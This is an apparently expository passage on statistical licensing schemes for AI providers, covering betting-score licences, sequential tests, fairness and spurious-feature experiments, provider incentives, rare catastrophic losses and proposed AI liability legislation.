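Whether this is a real loss depends on why the regulator set separate limits. If all the harms are equally bad, the total was always the better measure, and mixing only shows that the rule was badly drafted. If each harm falls on a different group and no group should bear more than 2%, the mixture does what the regulator intended, and forbidding the hull excludes acceptable systems.

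### Longer tests can enforce more

The argument about averages applies only to a single piece of evidence. Over 1,000 answers, the mixture will produce about 15 harmful answers of each kind, while neither G nor H can produce both kinds. A licence that pays only for records with both kinds can therefore deter G and H while admitting the mixture. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Power-one sequential tests for $\mathcal{P}$ against $\mathcal{P}^c$*, consider independent draws from one fixed distribution. They prove that if the forbidden set is compact (a somewhat stronger condition than closed), a single test can keep the false-alarm rate below any chosen level and still eventually detect every distribution outside the set. The set need not be convex, but distributions outside but close to it can take a very long time to detect.

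This changes how to interpret one of Singh and colleagues' experiments. They forbade three distributions over three outcomes, each giving two outcomes a probability of 35% and the third 30%. A provider mixed the three equally, which gave each outcome a probability of 1/3. A "naive" regulator, who compared the results only with the three forbidden distributions, granted a licence, while a regulator who forbade all their mixtures did not. On a single draw, the naive licence pays only (1/3)/0.35, or about 95% of the fee, whatever the outcome, so the provider can profit only over many draws. Even when the provider does profit, the naive regulator is enforcing the written rule correctly, because the mixture is not on the list, so a regulator who objects to the mixture has to forbid it.

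### From bets to licences

Bates and colleagues showed that a licence deters non-compliant providers exactly when $\pi/C$, the ratio of permitted earnings to the licence fee, is a valid betting score against the claim that the provider is non-compliant. The earlier bet against "the failure rate is at least 1%" reached a score of 20 after 332 clean trials. Under a licence based on that bet, a provider that pays a \$1 million fee and achieves the same result would be allowed to earn up to \$20 million.

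A provider that pays a fee $C$ to take a pass-or-fail test earns $R$ if it passes and nothing if it fails, so the test deters non-compliant providers only if its false-pass rate is at most $C/R$. With a \$50 million fee and a \$10 billion market, the highest allowable rate is 0.5%. Testing the 1% requirement at that rate takes 528 trials without a failure, compared with 299 at the conventional 5% level. Bates and colleagues calculated that, with the same fee and market, a company could expect to make \$444 million by submitting a placebo through a drug approval route that passes 4.94% of placebos. A test that is too strict can also deter compliant providers. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues with a fee of 15% of the market, the strictest tests passed compliant providers less than 15% of the time, so none of them entered.

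Regulators can also pay in stages. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show that if the provider gets its whole reward when it stops, the scheme deters non-compliant providers under every stopping rule exactly when the reward divided by the fee is an e-process. Milestone payments work too. If a licence pays $r_j$ the first time the score reaches $a_j$, it deters when

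$$\sum_j \frac{r_j}{a_j} \le C,$$

because a non-compliant provider reaches $a_j$ with probability at most $1/a_j$. With a fee of 100, the regulator could promise 500 at a score of 10 and another 1,000 at a score of 20.

A provider's choice of licence may not reveal what it knows. If the market cap is high enough, a provider with a true failure rate of 0.5% maximises its expected payment by betting on a rate of zero. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal-Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, finds the same incentive to exaggerate in likelihood-ratio licences for normally distributed data, and designs other licence menus under which an honest report pays best.

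### Experiments on spurious features and fairness

Singh and colleagues tried a betting licence on Waterbirds, a set of images in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear against water, so a classifier can do well in training by relying on the background. The non-compliant provider used ordinary training, and the compliant one used a method that protects the worst-performing group. The forbidden set contained every mixture of the ordinary model's behaviour and random guessing. The fee was 15 and the cap was 250. The test used the first 300 images to find the closest forbidden distribution. After that, the compliant provider's licence grew to the cap, while the other provider never recovered its fee. The difference came from hard images, such as waterbirds on land.

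This is an easy test for the scheme because Singh and colleagues built the forbidden set from the same model the scheme had to detect. A model that relied on backgrounds in a different way could fall outside the set and would then be classed as compliant.

The fairness experiment required the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions to be below 0.6. The regulator did not list the forbidden distributions. Instead, the licence compared predictions in pairs, with one person from each group, and multiplied its value by

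$$1 + \lambda\,\big(0.6 - |Y_0 - Y_1|\big),$$

where $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ are 1 for a positive prediction and 0 otherwise, and the provider chooses $\lambda \ge 0$. The average difference within pairs is never smaller than the gap, so non-compliant providers can expect no profit. But it can be larger. One group had a positive rate of 10%, so with a gap of $\Gamma$ the two predictions differ with probability $0.18 + 0.8\,\Gamma$. This reaches 0.6 at a gap of 0.525, and compliant providers with gaps between 0.525 and 0.6 can't profit. At 0.5 the expected gain is tiny, and in the simulations compliant providers entered only once their gap was down to about 0.45.

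### What providers must know and want

The scheme relies on providers to work out their expected profit, so they must know their own evidence distribution. Suppose a developer knows only that its failure rate is between 0.5% and 2%. The single-task licence, which has a fee of 100, then has an expected value between about 99 and 100.5. Under Γ-maximin the developer stays out, even if its true rate is 0.5%. An overconfident developer with a rate of 2% may enter. The betting score still offers some protection, because the chance that such a developer's licence ever reaches 20 times the fee is at most 5%.

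Bates and colleagues show that risk-averse providers with bad products also stay out, but some with good products may too. A provider with a rate of 0.5% that bets on a rate of zero over 332 trials expects to receive 5.3 times its fee but gets nothing 81% of the time. The opposite problem seems more likely in AI, where a company that wants a release to impress investors or keep up with a rival may accept an expected loss on the licence.

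Providers must also not manipulate the test data. Ramdas calls strategic manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle". In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) address one form of cheating, where a provider quietly sends requests to a cheaper model. They design payments that depend on continuing betting tests and remain sound when customers can leave at any time. A licence based on one early test does not protect against a later switch, and *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found no clause guaranteeing that a specific model will stay stable in any provider contract it examined.

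### Rare catastrophes

The theorem also requires the non-compliant set to be closed, and rare disasters can violate this condition. Suppose a rule requires a system's average benefit to be above zero, with no limit on how large a loss can be. System S always yields a benefit of 1. A second system does the same, except that each use has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of about a million, which brings its average down to zero. In a test of 1,000 uses, the two systems give identical results 99.9% of the time. A licence that deters the second system can therefore pay S at most 1/0.999 times the fee on average, a profit of about 0.1%.

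Rarer and larger disasters push the profit towards zero. Ramdas proves that if losses have no limit, no valid licence based on a fixed number of trials gives any compliant provider an expected profit. This is because a sequence of non-compliant systems can approach a compliant one, so the set of non-compliant systems is not closed. Singh and colleagues say that regulators can put a threshold on any moment of the evidence, such as its average, but this needs a limit on losses. Even with a limit of a million, S would need about 690,000 trials before any valid licence could double its fee on average.

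The market cap also limits only the provider's stake, not the harm to others. With the \$50 million fee and the \$10 billion market, a pass-or-fail test may let through 0.5% of the non-compliant systems that enter. If each could do \$1 trillion of damage, the expected harm per entrant would be as high as \$5 billion, 100 times the fee. The scheme depends on such providers staying out, but at that false-pass rate they expect to break even, so any small outside benefit would attract them.

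Liability could make a provider count some of the harm it would otherwise ignore. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for misuse of advanced models. But a company worth \$20 billion can't pay for \$1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit makes it count at most 2% of the harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models directly. Blocking a model doesn't depend on the provider's view of its profits, but officials would still need evidence about failures that ordinary tests almost never produce.
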